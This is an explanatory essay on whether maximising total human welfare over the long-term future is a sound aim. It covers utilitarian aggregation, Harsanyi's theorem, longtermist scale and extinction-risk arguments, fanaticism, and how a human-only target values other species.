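# Is maximising total human welfare a sound aim for the long-term future, and what would it mean for other species?

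## What it means to aim the long-term future at human welfare

One proposal for the long-term future is to maximise the total welfare of all humans who will ever live. Welfare, which philosophers also call "well-being", is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The proposal comes from utilitarianism, the moral tradition that Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed in Britain between the late eighteenth and the late nineteenth century. Mulgan, in *Utilitarianism*, identifies the impartial promotion of well-being as the tradition's defining feature.

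The restriction to humans also comes from welfare economics, the branch of economics that makes ethical judgements about policies. Welfare economists normally assume that only human well-being counts for its own sake, a view Johansson-Stenman (2018) calls "anthropocentric welfarism" in *Animal Welfare and Social Decisions*. When economists do consider animals, they treat them as resources, biodiversity or food, as Carlier and Treich (2020) observe in *Directly Valuing Animal Welfare in (Environmental) Economics*. A good deal of policy analysis therefore takes the human-only target for granted.

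Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Familiar calls for long-term thinking about climate or poverty concern the coming decades or perhaps the next century, but longtermists care about effects thousands or even millions of years away, as Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) explain in *Essays on Longtermism*. Longtermism does not specify what would make that future better, so a longtermist could aim at human welfare, the welfare of everything that feels, or something other than welfare.

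### The target as a formula

Number the humans who will ever live from 1 to n, and let u(i) stand for the welfare of person i over a whole lifetime. The target is to make

V = u(1) + u(2) + … + u(n)

as large as possible. Past people belong in the sum, but their part of it stays the same whatever anyone does now. The number n does not stay the same. It depends on births, policies and disasters, so there are two ways to raise V: make lives better, or make more good lives.

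Adding up people's welfare makes sense only if the numbers meet some conditions. Mogensen (2019), in *What does the future ask of us?*, requires welfare to be comparable between persons and cardinally measurable, which means that one can say how much bigger one gain is than another. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, adds that the sum needs a zero point, which philosophers generally put where a life becomes worth living. Moving the zero point can change which population has the higher total. Ten people at level 10 make a total of 100, and twenty-five people at level 3 make 75. If the zero point is set two points lower, everyone scores two more, and the totals become 120 and 125. The larger population now has the higher total, even though nobody's life has changed.

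The letter u is short for "utility". Broome complains in *Lessons from economics* that economists use the word both for a person's good and for a number that merely represents preferences, higher for whatever the person prefers. The two differ whenever people prefer what is worse for them. In the formula, u(i) measures only welfare.

Nobody knows which future will follow from a given choice, so in practice the target is the expected value of V, which is the sum of the totals in all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, illustrates the rule with a choice between a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 50% chance of saving 150. The first saves 100 lives in expectation and the second 75, so the first is the better choice under this rule. This way of handling risk is disputable, because it makes a certain gain exactly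 as good as an even chance of double the gain or nothing, and a cautious planner might reasonably prefer the certain gain.

### Five choices inside the sum

The aim of maximising total human welfare combines at least five claims: only welfare counts, only human welfare counts, welfare adds up across people, all times count equally, and the goal is the largest total rather than a sufficient one. These claims are largely separable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks the utilitarianism of Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick into eleven claims and notes that most pairs of them are logically independent, so a person can drop one and keep the rest. Much of the argument about the long-term future consists of people accepting some of these claims and rejecting others.

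Welfarism is the view that only welfare counts. On this view, a forest, a painting or a fair distribution has value only so far as it makes someone's life go better. Opponents can agree that welfare is important, but they think other things count too, such as ecological value, beauty, equality, or people getting what they deserve.

Aiming only at human welfare is a form of anthropocentrism, the view that only humans matter in their own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) describes a weaker form, in which other things have some value in themselves, but so little that human interests nearly always take priority. If only human welfare counts, a bee still matters if it pollinates a crop that people eat, but its own feelings, if it has any, do not.

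Aiming only at human welfare departs from the utilitarian tradition that the aim came from. Mulgan presents utilitarians as impartial between species, because they define well-being without mentioning *Homo sapiens* and treat the question of which creatures have it as a factual one. If well-being is pleasure and the absence of pain, every sentient animal has it. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them, and the all-sentient target is the aim of maximising the sum of welfare over all beings with that capacity. Someone who adopts this target can still hold that a human has more at stake than a spider, but the reason would be that human terror or delight may be greater than anything a spider can feel, not that the human belongs to a particular species. Researchers now try to estimate such differences as "welfare ranges".

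Adding up welfare gives the total view, on which one population is better than another if and only if its sum of welfare is higher. *Population Ethics*, another chapter of the same textbook, expresses this sum as N × Q, the number of individuals times their average quality of life. One objection is that the sum doesn't depend on how welfare is distributed, so two lives at 10 and 2 are exactly as good as two lives at 6, where many economists and philosophers would prefer the equal pair. Another is that numbers can make up for quality, which leads to what is known as the repugnant conclusion: a vast population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives. The best-known alternative ranks populations by average welfare, regardless of their size.

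Giving welfare equal weight at all times rules out pure time preference, which means giving welfare less weight only because it comes later, but it allows some other kinds of discounting. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of going extinct in each period, a generation a thousand periods ahead has about a 37% chance of existing, so its welfare enters the expected total at about 37% of its full value. Economists also discount future money because richer people gain less from an extra dollar. Neither practice treats later welfare as less important in itself, which most utilitarian philosophers refuse to do. The choice of discount rate makes a large difference. At 5% a year, Mulgan calculates, spending one dollar today to avert a catastrophe five hundred years from now is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would cost at least about $137 billion.

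Instead of maximising welfare, a planner could set a floor, such as a decent life for everyone in every generation, and accept any future that meets it. Philosophers call this satisficing. Its weakness is that it treats a good future and a far better one as equally acceptable once both meet the floor. But it also leaves later generations room to pursue things other than welfare, and doesn't oblige anyone to produce as much welfare as possible, which makes it attractive.

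### What welfare consists in

None of this fixes what u(i) measures. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* surveys.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. In Bentham's version, only the intensity and duration of these feelings matter. A standard objection is that a barely sentient oyster's life of faint pleasures would then be better than eighty years of rich human life, provided the oyster lived long enough. Many people would choose the human life no matter how long the oyster lived. Robert Nozick raised a different objection with his "experience machine", which would give people whatever experiences they most wanted. Most people who hear of it feel that a life spent inside would lack something, however pleasant it was.

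Desire theorists identify welfare with getting what one wants. Economists took to this account because choices reveal preferences, which can then be measured in money. But choices show only how each person ranks the options, and adding up welfare across people also requires knowing whether Smith's preference is stronger than Jones's. People can also want peculiar things. John Rawls imagined a brilliant and fully informed mathematician who wants above all to count blades of grass, and it is hard to be confident that a lifetime of counting would be the best life for her.

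Objective list theorists hold that certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship, improve a life, and not merely because people enjoy or want them. Critics find this élitist because someone has to decide what goes on the list. Defenders can reply that a theory may be élitist and still true, or they can revise the theory so that an item counts only when the person also enjoys or wants it.

The choice among the three accounts of welfare affects how other species fare. A hedonist must accept that anything that feels has welfare, whereas a list theorist who cares mainly about knowledge and achievement will find little of either in a hen's life. Most philosophers assume that one account fits every creature whose life can go well or badly, though some, including Christine Korsgaard, would use one account for humans and another for other animals.

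### Which future is better, and what anyone ought to do

Philosophers call a ranking of states of affairs from better to worse an axiology. Greaves argues that any plausible ethics includes an axiology, even an ethics that strictly limits what people may do in pursuit of the good. But an axiology alone does not determine how people should act. Someone could accept that V ranks futures correctly and still deny that it is permissible to kill an innocent person to raise V.

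Mogensen shows why the gap matters using a standard economic model of saving. The model assumes that every generation is the same size, capital earns 4% per period, extinction has a 0.1% chance per period, and a given percentage rise in consumption is equally valuable to rich and poor. Maximising expected total welfare then requires each generation to save about 97% of its output. One response is to change how outcomes are ranked, by discounting later welfare or giving more weight to equality. Mogensen prefers Derek Parfit's suggestion to keep the ranking but deny that people must always bring about the best outcome. On that view, saving 97% would produce a better future, but nobody would be obliged to live on 3% of their income to bring it about.

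Longtermists also treat the two questions separately. Thornley's *Summary* of a paper by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill distinguishes the claim that far-future effects matter most to how good an action is from the claim that they matter most to what people should do. To get from the first claim to the second, Greaves and MacAskill add a premise: if some actions have much better effects than all the rest, require comparatively little sacrifice from the agent and break no serious moral constraint, people should do one of them. This premise is much weaker than a duty to maximise, because it does not apply where achieving the better future would require great sacrifice or a serious wrong.

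So an objection to maximising human welfare can be about what we have a duty to do or about how we rank possible futures. People who object that it would demand too much of those alive today are disputing the duty and can still accept the ranking, while people who object that it ignores animals are disputing the ranking itself.

### Two futures, three scores

An invented example shows how much the choices matter. It measures all welfare on one scale, where zero is the point at which a life becomes worth living. In the Crowded future, 20 billion people live over the whole period with an average lifetime welfare of 5, and they raise 100 billion farm animals whose welfare is slightly below zero. In the Spacious future, 8 billion people live over the same period with an average of 10, and there are 10 billion animals whose lives are mildly good.

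| | Crowded | Spacious |
|---|---|---|
| People (billions) | 20 | 8 |
| Average human welfare | 5 | 10 |
| Animals (billions) | 100 | 10 |
| Average animal welfare | −1 | +1 |
| **Human total** (billions of units) | **100** | 80 |
| **Human average** | 5 | **10** |
| **All-sentient total** (billions of units) | 0 | **90** |

The Crowded future has higher total human welfare, 100 to 80, but lower average human welfare, 5 to 10. Its total welfare across all sentient beings is much lower, because the animals' suffering cancels the entire human gain. A planner who wanted only to keep average human welfare above 4 would accept either future.

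The all-sentient verdict is also less secure than it looks, because it depends on how an animal's welfare converts into human units. Suppose the table overstates the animals' welfare tenfold, so that the true averages are −0.1 and +0.1. The all-sentient totals become 90 for Crowded and 81 for Spacious, so Crowded now ranks higher. The two futures tie when the animal values are about 18% of those in the table. Two people who agree on every moral principle and every headcount could therefore still choose opposite futures because they disagree about what a hen can feel.

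### The rival positions

There are five main positions on what the aim should be. Defenders of the human-only target want the largest possible sum of human welfare across all time. Enlightened anthropocentrists, whose main concern is environmental policy, argue that duties to present and future people give us enough reason to protect other species and the natural world. Supporters of the all-sentient target would include the welfare of every creature that can feel in the sum. Critics of welfarism hold that any welfare total, however many creatures it counts, leaves out the value of nature or the rights of individuals. Others would set no target yet and keep humanity's options open until we better understand what is worth aiming at.

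## The case for maximising total human welfare over the long run

The case starts from the idea that it makes no moral difference when a person lives. Sidgwick (1907) held in *The Methods of Ethics* that, from a universal point of view, a person's happiness is worth the same in whatever period they live. He gave distant benefits less weight only to the extent that they were more uncertain. Like most utilitarians, he counted every sentient being, not only humans.

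Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, brought the idea into economics when he asked how much of its income a nation should save. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments and blamed the habit on "the weakness of the imagination". Even a discount rate of about 0.7% a year makes an enjoyment today count twice as much as the same enjoyment a century later. Over two thousand years the ratio grows to about a million, so a Roman planner who used that rate would have given one contemporary as much weight as a million people living now.

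Ramsey's model, like the one Mogensen uses, implies very high saving. Ramsey imagined a community that lives for ever and saves until it reaches the highest level of enjoyment it can attain, which he named "Bliss". In his illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300 of it. He admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest, and that his most serious omission was the chance of wars and earthquakes destroying what people had saved.

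Economists are more divided than moral philosophers about pure time preference. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) cite a survey of specialists in discounting in which 38% agreed with Ramsey. Some philosophers think a generation may favour its own contemporaries, as parents may favour their children. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any plausible favouritism of this kind would defeat their argument, but they concede that even a modest rate of pure time preference would.

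### Why welfare should add up

Someone could treat all centuries alike and still not want to add up welfare, perhaps because they care about equality or the worst off. The early utilitarians offered little argument against this view. As Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Bentham told his readers to sum welfare but never explained why this was right.

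The economist John Harsanyi offered an explanation in 1955. His aggregation theorem is about prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. It has three premises:

- The ranking of prospects from better to worse overall obeys expected utility theory.
- For each person, the ranking of prospects from better to worse for that person also obeys expected utility theory.
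- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle.

A ranking obeys expected utility theory if one can give each outcome a number such that the better prospect is always the one with the higher probability-weighted average. Let v(i) be the number that represents person i's ranking. Harsanyi proved that, for a fixed population, the overall ranking must follow a weighted sum,

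a(1)v(1) + a(2)v(2) + … + a(n)v(n),

where every weight a(i) is positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an example to show why individual welfare is added up to get overall value. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one coin toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Both tosses give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The tosses are therefore equally good for each of them and, by the Pareto principle, equally good overall.

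Let G stand for the overall value of an outcome, with Ann's fruit listed first. Under expected utility theory the value of a toss is the average of its two outcomes, so

½G(apple, strawberry) + ½G(coconut, coconut) = ½G(apple, coconut) + ½G(coconut, strawberry).

Set the value of two coconuts at zero and double both sides:

G(apple, strawberry) = G(apple, coconut) + G(coconut, strawberry).

So the value of pleasing both people is the value of pleasing Ann plus the value of pleasing Bob. When only Ann's fruit varies, the Pareto principle requires the overall ranking to match hers, so her term in the sum is her utility multiplied by a constant. The same goes for Bob, and the two constants are the weights.

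The first toss always leaves Ann and Bob equally well off, while the second always leaves one better off than the other. Anyone who accepts the Pareto principle has to judge the tosses equally good despite this difference, but Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject it.

The theorem also allows unequal weights. To justify equal weights, Harsanyi used a second argument, in which an impartial observer chooses a society and has an equal chance of being any of its members. An observer who follows expected utility theory will pick the society with the highest average utility, which for a fixed population is also the one with the highest total. Neither argument settles whether extra people add value.

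Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics but denied that it leads to utilitarianism. The number v(i) comes from a ranking of gambles, and the premises don't imply that it measures how much welfare a person has. It might instead be the square root of welfare, if a safe middling life is better for a person than a gamble with the same average welfare. All three premises could still hold, but the theorem would then yield a sum of square roots. Two people with welfare of 100 and 0 have a higher total than two people with 49 and 36 (100 against 85), but the sum of their square roots is lower (10 against 13), so the second pair would count as better overall.

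Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory supplied one, so there was no independent measure for Harsanyi to confuse with his own. On her view, the dispute is about words. This reply works less well against a hedonist such as Sidgwick, who thought that people can at least roughly compare the intensity of any pleasure with that of any other. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) instead strengthen the theorem's assumptions until its conclusion has a utilitarian reading. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, but he is not persuaded that it rescues Harsanyi's argument.

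Harsanyi therefore gives a good reason to think that value adds up across people, but a weaker reason to think that what adds up is welfare. This weakness may not matter much for the long-term future, because Greaves and MacAskill find that their argument still holds, with minor changes, if the worse off get extra weight.

### The argument from scale

If welfare adds up across all people at all times, the possible total depends heavily on how many people could exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated this number in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10 trillion (10¹³) stars. If each star could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once, and every second of delay in settling the supercluster would forgo about 10¹⁴ lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives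 a second.

Bostrom concluded that humanity should put care before speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could now cause or prevent would last years or decades. He estimated that reducing the risk of permanently losing this future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that impact on the far future, from about a century ahead, is the most important feature of our actions today. Their argument doesn't depend on humanity settling the Virgo Supercluster. It compares the best that money can do for the far future with the best it can do for people now, and it starts from the number of people still to come. Thornley calculates that if there is even a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years for which the Earth stays habitable, with ten billion lives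 a century, the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion. That is a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived, which Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, puts at around 100 billion.

Newberry's scenarios, which Greaves and MacAskill adopt, run from there to numbers that are hard to take in:

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
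|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The table includes digital minds because Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for any descendants of comparable moral status, biological or not. They leave today's farm animals aside to avoid comparing welfare between species.

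The largest scenarios dominate the expected number of future people. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves that number, while a 0.01% chance that biological humans will fill the Milky Way adds 10³² to it. Greaves and MacAskill think that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, but they also run the argument with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, the figure for a future confined to Earth.

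Their benchmark for helping people now is distributing insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table gives the expected number of lives, or the equivalent in value, that they calculate for $100 spent on each alternative.

| $100 spent on | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
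| Preventing extreme pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the first two columns of figures, every long-term option beats bednets. In the last column, asteroid detection does much worse than bednets, pandemic prevention does slightly worse, and only AI safety still does better. The AI safety figures are also the least certain. Greaves and MacAskill say that there is no hard quantitative evidence on what such work achieves, so they assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. So if humanity stays on Earth, the case for putting the far future first depends on a judgement about AI safety work that nobody has been able to test.

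### How extinction risk affects the sum

A simple model shows why extinction figures so heavily in these arguments. Suppose that N people live in each century and that the risk of extinction is h per century, for ever. The next century happens with probability 1 − h, the one after it with probability (1 − h)², and so on. Counting the present century, the expected number of people is

N[1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …] = N/h.

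With ten billion people per century and a 1% risk of extinction each century, the expected number of future people is one trillion. If a reform permanently lowered the risk to 0.9%, that number would rise to about 1.11 trillion, a gain of 111 billion lives. Doubling the welfare of everyone alive this century would add as much welfare as ten billion extra lives at today's average. The reduction in risk is therefore worth about eleven times as much, if average welfare stays the same and extra good lives count as gains.

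The size of this benefit depends on the reduction being permanent. If the same reform lowers the risk for this century only, it adds a 0.1% chance of reaching a later future that contains one trillion people in expectation. That is worth one billion lives, which is less than doubling present welfare. Even removing this century's risk altogether would add only h × N/h = N, or one century's population, however small h is. This would still be a huge benefit, but far less than 10²⁴ lives.

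This argument for protecting humanity is also weaker if the risk of extinction stays high every century, because a given reduction in this century's risk then saves fewer expected lives. At 10% per century the expected number of people is only 100 billion, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives instead of one billion. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar result with an economic model in which individuals die and families continue. Having children can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction, so people who take extinction seriously discount the future more and have less reason to invest in preventing it.

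Defenders can reply that the danger need not last. If the risk is 1% this century and then falls to 0.001% per century for good, the later future contains 10¹⁵ people in expectation, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth a trillion lives. Settling other planets might reduce the risk this much, since one disaster could no longer reach everyone, but the evidence doesn't settle whether the risk will fall that far. Researchers whom Greaves and MacAskill cite infer from the age of our species that natural hazards alone would leave humanity at least 87,000 more years in expectation, which suggests a natural risk of at most about 0.1% per century. Technology can protect people from those hazards, but it also creates new ones.

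A defender also doesn't have to believe that the risk will fall. Even a 1% chance of the safe future contributes ten trillion people to the expected total, ten times as many as in the constant-risk model. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, notes that David Thorstad has argued against large estimates of the expected future population, but finds a reply by Richard Yetter Chappell persuasive. These disputes are about how large the total is likely to be and what would raise it, so someone who expects humanity to die out within a few centuries can still think that a higher total is better.

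### Whether anyone can foresee the effects

Most of what people do now will probably make no predictable difference in a thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this is true of many decisions, so they look for states of the world that last once they begin. Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again, and survival may be another. An action that changes which of these states the world enters can have lasting effects.

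A more radical worry is that we are clueless even about the expected effects of our actions. The day someone goes shopping can change which children other people conceive, and so who is alive centuries later. But nobody has reason to think these effects would be better for one day than another, and Greaves and MacAskill argue that for ordinary choices they cancel out in expectation. Research meant to prevent a catastrophe is different, because it is at least somewhat more likely to prevent one than cause one.

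The hardest example Greaves and MacAskill consider is a medieval longtermist, who could not have known about the scientific and industrial revolutions and might have tried to secure a good future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence. We may be missing something just as important. They reply that a rational person can set aside some probability for possibilities nobody has thought of and then act on the best estimates available. That may show that the medieval longtermist was not irrational, but it offers little assurance that acting on such estimates does any good. They also suggest spending money on research, or saving it until people know more, which is a better answer.

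The estimates may also be too arbitrary to rely on. Greaves and MacAskill find that AI safety loses to bednets if the future holds only 10¹⁴ people, the risk of catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion has a 0.001% chance of preventing it, a combination they call unreasonable. But on the Earth-only estimate, AI safety beats bednets by a factor of 4,000, and experts have disagreed by more than that about other risks. One study that Greaves and MacAskill cite used three methods to calculate the chance of an extinction-level pandemic within a century, and the estimates ranged from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, a factor of 12,000. With a larger future population, the margin far exceeds such disagreements, so the comparison depends mostly on how many people the future will hold.

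Christian Tarsney's "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism" models the chance that later events will wipe out whatever difference an action makes. Long-term projects still did better in expected value, but on some plausible assumptions they did so only because of tiny chances of astronomical payoffs. In "The Scope of Longtermism", Thorstad argues that actions with such large long-term benefits are rare, so longtermism may hold for a philanthropist who can fund anything but fail for most other decisions. This is compatible with the view of Greaves and MacAskill, who defend longtermism mainly for choices about spending and careers. In "Minimal and Expansive Longtermism", Greaves and Tarsney also find a gap between the modest longtermism that the standard arguments establish and a more sweeping form.

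If these doubts are right, people have fewer ways of raising total welfare than longtermists believe. But the doubts do not show that a different total, or something other than a total, would be a better aim. A planner who could foresee only the next fifty years would do what seemed best for those years, and could still want total welfare over the long run to be as large as possible.

### Tiny chances of vast value

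Suppose a rescuer can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always ranks such gambles above the safe option once the prize is large enough, and maximising expected total welfare is fanatical in this sense. The objection to fanaticism would apply even if everyone could forecast the probabilities exactly, but it does not challenge how the theory ranks outcomes that are certain to happen.

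It is hard to avoid fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous prize can be better than a certain benefit. Greaves and MacAskill report an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that begins with a certain benefit and moves through a long series of gambles. Each gamble is very slightly less likely to pay off than the one before, but its prize is far larger. If each step is an improvement, and "better than" carries over from step to step, then the last gamble is better than the certain benefit. To avoid this conclusion, one must say that at some step no prize, however large, could make up for a minute drop in the chance of winning it. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity and show that it leads to extreme caution in other cases.

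The probabilities may also not be so tiny. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society spending $1 billion on AI safety might have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. People take precautions against smaller risks, such as wearing a helmet on a 35-mile cycle ride, where the risk of death is about one in a million. But on the same figures, a single donor giving $10,000 would change the odds of catastrophe by only about one in ten billion. So a government could pursue the long-term total without being fanatical, while an individual might not. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively accept the expected-value reasoning in both cases, but they regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

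Many critics reject longtermism without examining such figures, because they think it depends on an implausible moral theory. Wilkinson examines what that rejection commits them to. He compares two outcomes. In the first, people now alive have excellent lives and many more future people have lives that are merely all right. In the second, the present generation has lives that are merely all right and the future people have excellent ones. The choice between the outcomes changes when couples meet and conceive, so different future people exist in each. A critic can therefore say that the second outcome is worse for everyone alive now and better for nobody, since its future people would not otherwise have existed.

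But if the future population in the second outcome is at least slightly larger, that outcome has more total welfare, higher average welfare and less inequality. A critic who denies that it is better must hold that an outcome can have all three advantages and still not be better. The same reasoning would excuse a generation that used up natural resources for its own comfort and left its successors much poorer, provided that conserving the resources would have led to different people being born. Wilkinson thinks these implications are probably harder to accept than longtermism, and that sceptics would do better to argue about the facts. However, someone who cares about average welfare or equality rather than the total can accept the same comparison, so his argument supports concern for how well future people live more strongly than it supports maximising their total welfare.

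## The case for counting other species only through human interests

None of the arguments for adding up welfare across the centuries justifies counting only humans. Sidgwick counted every sentient being, and Greaves and MacAskill leave farm animals out mainly to avoid comparing welfare between species. Anyone who wants to maximise only human welfare therefore needs a separate argument for leaving other species out. Some argue that people owe nothing to animals themselves. Others argue that aiming at human welfare will protect animals well enough, or that a more ambitious aim wouldn't work.

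### What an animal is worth in a human total

If we count only human welfare, an animal matters only through its effect on people's lives, most obviously as food. Agricultural economists treat farm animals as inputs for producing meat, milk and eggs. Carlier and Treich found that a standard handbook of the field has one index entry on animals, "animal wastes".

Animals also keep ecosystems working. In *The Economics of Biodiversity*, his speech launching the review he led for the British Treasury, Dasgupta (2021) distinguishes three kinds of benefit. Organisms maintain the living world by pollinating plants and renewing soil, supply goods such as food and medicines, and give people landscapes to enjoy or hold sacred. *Nature as an Asset* (Dasgupta, 2024), the opening chapter of the review's book edition, cites an estimate that pollination adds £510–690 million a year to British farm output.

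People also care about animals they neither eat nor depend on. Economists measure this concern as willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get something. They ask people in surveys what they would pay to save a species or give hens more room, or they infer the amount from what people buy. If someone would pay $10 a year to get hens out of cages, the economist records an annual benefit of $10 to that person and none to the hens.

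People's purchases may understate their concern for farm animals. Everyone who cares about hens is pleased when hens live better, whoever pays for it, so each shopper has a reason to leave the expense to others. Shoppers may also persuade themselves that farm animals live well so that they can eat meat with less guilt. The economist Jayson Lusk has proposed tradable credits for animal welfare, modelled on emissions trading, which would let people pay for better conditions without buying the meat.

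The amounts follow human sympathies, whatever the method. *The Dasgupta Review and the problem of anthropocentrism* (Treich, 2022) cites evidence that people would rather save a gorilla than a beluga whale, and a beluga whale than a scallop. This ranking may roughly match what each animal can feel, but people also favour pandas for their baby faces, and they may value saving ten birds about as highly as a thousand. Metrick and Weitzman found that decisions under the US Endangered Species Act depended more on whether a species was a large, charismatic animal than on its chances of survival or the cost of protecting it.

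### Moral weight on loan

Suppose a region of one million households keeps two million hens in cages. Moving the hens to barns would cost $10 million a year and spare each hen one unit of suffering a year. Suppose also that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, so the move raises total human welfare whenever the households would together pay more than it costs.

| | Average willingness to pay | Total | Better for the human sum | Suffering the cages cause |
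|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a television film about the cages | $4 | $4 million | Cages | 2 million units |
| The year after the film | $15 | $15 million | Barns | 2 million units |
| Ten years later | $7 | $7 million | Cages | 2 million units |

The cages are equally bad for the hens at all three dates. Only the households' feelings change, so the hens gain and then lose their protection. Being more numerous might not help the hens either. Moving 20 million hens would cost $100 million, and if households still offered only $15 each, the hens would stay in their cages even in the year after the film.

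The best way to raise total human welfare here also depends on what welfare is. If welfare is pleasure, keeping the film off the air might be a cheaper way to raise the total than moving the hens, because people who never see the cages feel no distress. If welfare is getting what one wants, hiding the cages doesn't work, because people want the hens not to suffer.

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about what goals a very powerful AI system should have, proposes that animals hold moral weight on loan from the people who care about them, and he accepts that their protection therefore depends on human feeling. The loan is large for a kitten and small for a fish, and it varies with how visible the suffering is. This would explain why most countries prosecute cockfighting but let abattoirs kill chickens every day. On his account, the rules differ because they serve human consciences rather than chickens'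 interests.

Dearnaley's reasons are practical. A planner who counted every sentient creature's interests for their own sake would have to feed predators without letting them hunt, find birth control for millions of species that no longer died of hunger or disease, and decide what to do about parasites that can live only inside a host. Very small animals are so numerous that their interests might outweigh humanity's. Dearnaley thinks avoiding such results would take a great many arbitrary adjustments, and that a powerful AI system that got them wrong could drive humanity extinct. He would reconsider if technology made the task manageable.

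This is a good reason not to give such a target to a machine that nobody can correct, but a much weaker reason to deny that the suffering counts. One future can be better than another even if nobody knows how to bring it about, and a planner who counts animals could start with caged hens, whose suffering has a simple remedy, long before considering water fleas. Maximising human welfare also has alarming implications if taken literally, such as requiring people to save 97% of output, and its defenders usually respond by limiting the duty to maximise rather than by changing what counts.

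### Starting from human interests

The Dasgupta Review values nature through human interests, though it doesn't claim that only humans matter. Dasgupta calls this viewpoint "altogether limited" and admits that many people find it repugnant. He adopts it partly because those who see more in nature disagree about what they see. Uluru, a rock in central Australia, is sacred to the Pitjantjatjara and the Ganges to Hindus, but the stories behind them differ. Others hold that all life has value in itself, although scientists know of only a few species that can feel, out of the 8 to 20 million on Earth.

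His other reason is that if biodiversity is worth protecting for people's sake alone, the case for protecting it could only get stronger if it were also sacred. Resilience's *The value of biodiversity* (2021) describes this as arguing "the minimum case".

Let H be a policy's benefit to people and A its benefit to everything else that might matter. If H is positive and A is not negative, then H + A is positive, and a planner can approve the policy without deciding whether rivers or frogs have value of their own. But if H is 10 and A is −30, a planner who counts only H will approve a policy that does more harm than good. The same planner will reject policies that make people slightly worse off but help animals a lot. The barns may be such a policy in years when few households are thinking about hens.

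Bryan Norton, an American environmental philosopher, gave a reason to expect H and A to agree. His convergence hypothesis holds that policies which serve the whole human species over the long run will also serve nature, and vice versa. He reads human interests broadly, to include both felt preferences, which are what people want today, and considered preferences, which they would still hold after careful thought about the facts and their own ideals. People's felt preferences may favour clearing a forest for timber. Their considered preferences may favour keeping it, because their descendants will need clean water and because time in a forest can change what people want from life. If Norton is right, environmentalists who disagree about whether nature has value in itself can still campaign for the same laws.

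The hypothesis is empirical, so what human prosperity has done to other animals can count for or against it. Treich agrees that interests often coincide, and his main example is eating less meat, which would spare farm animals and free land for wildlife. He also describes cases where they conflict. In 1995 conservationists returned wolves to Yellowstone National Park, where elk were eating young aspens before the trees could grow. One wolf kills about 20 elk a year, and the surviving elk hide in the woods, where they eat less well. On Great Bird Island, off Antigua, conservationists exterminated the rats to save the world's rarest snake. Treich does not say how those rats died, but yellow phosphorus, a poison used against feral pigs, can take several days to kill.

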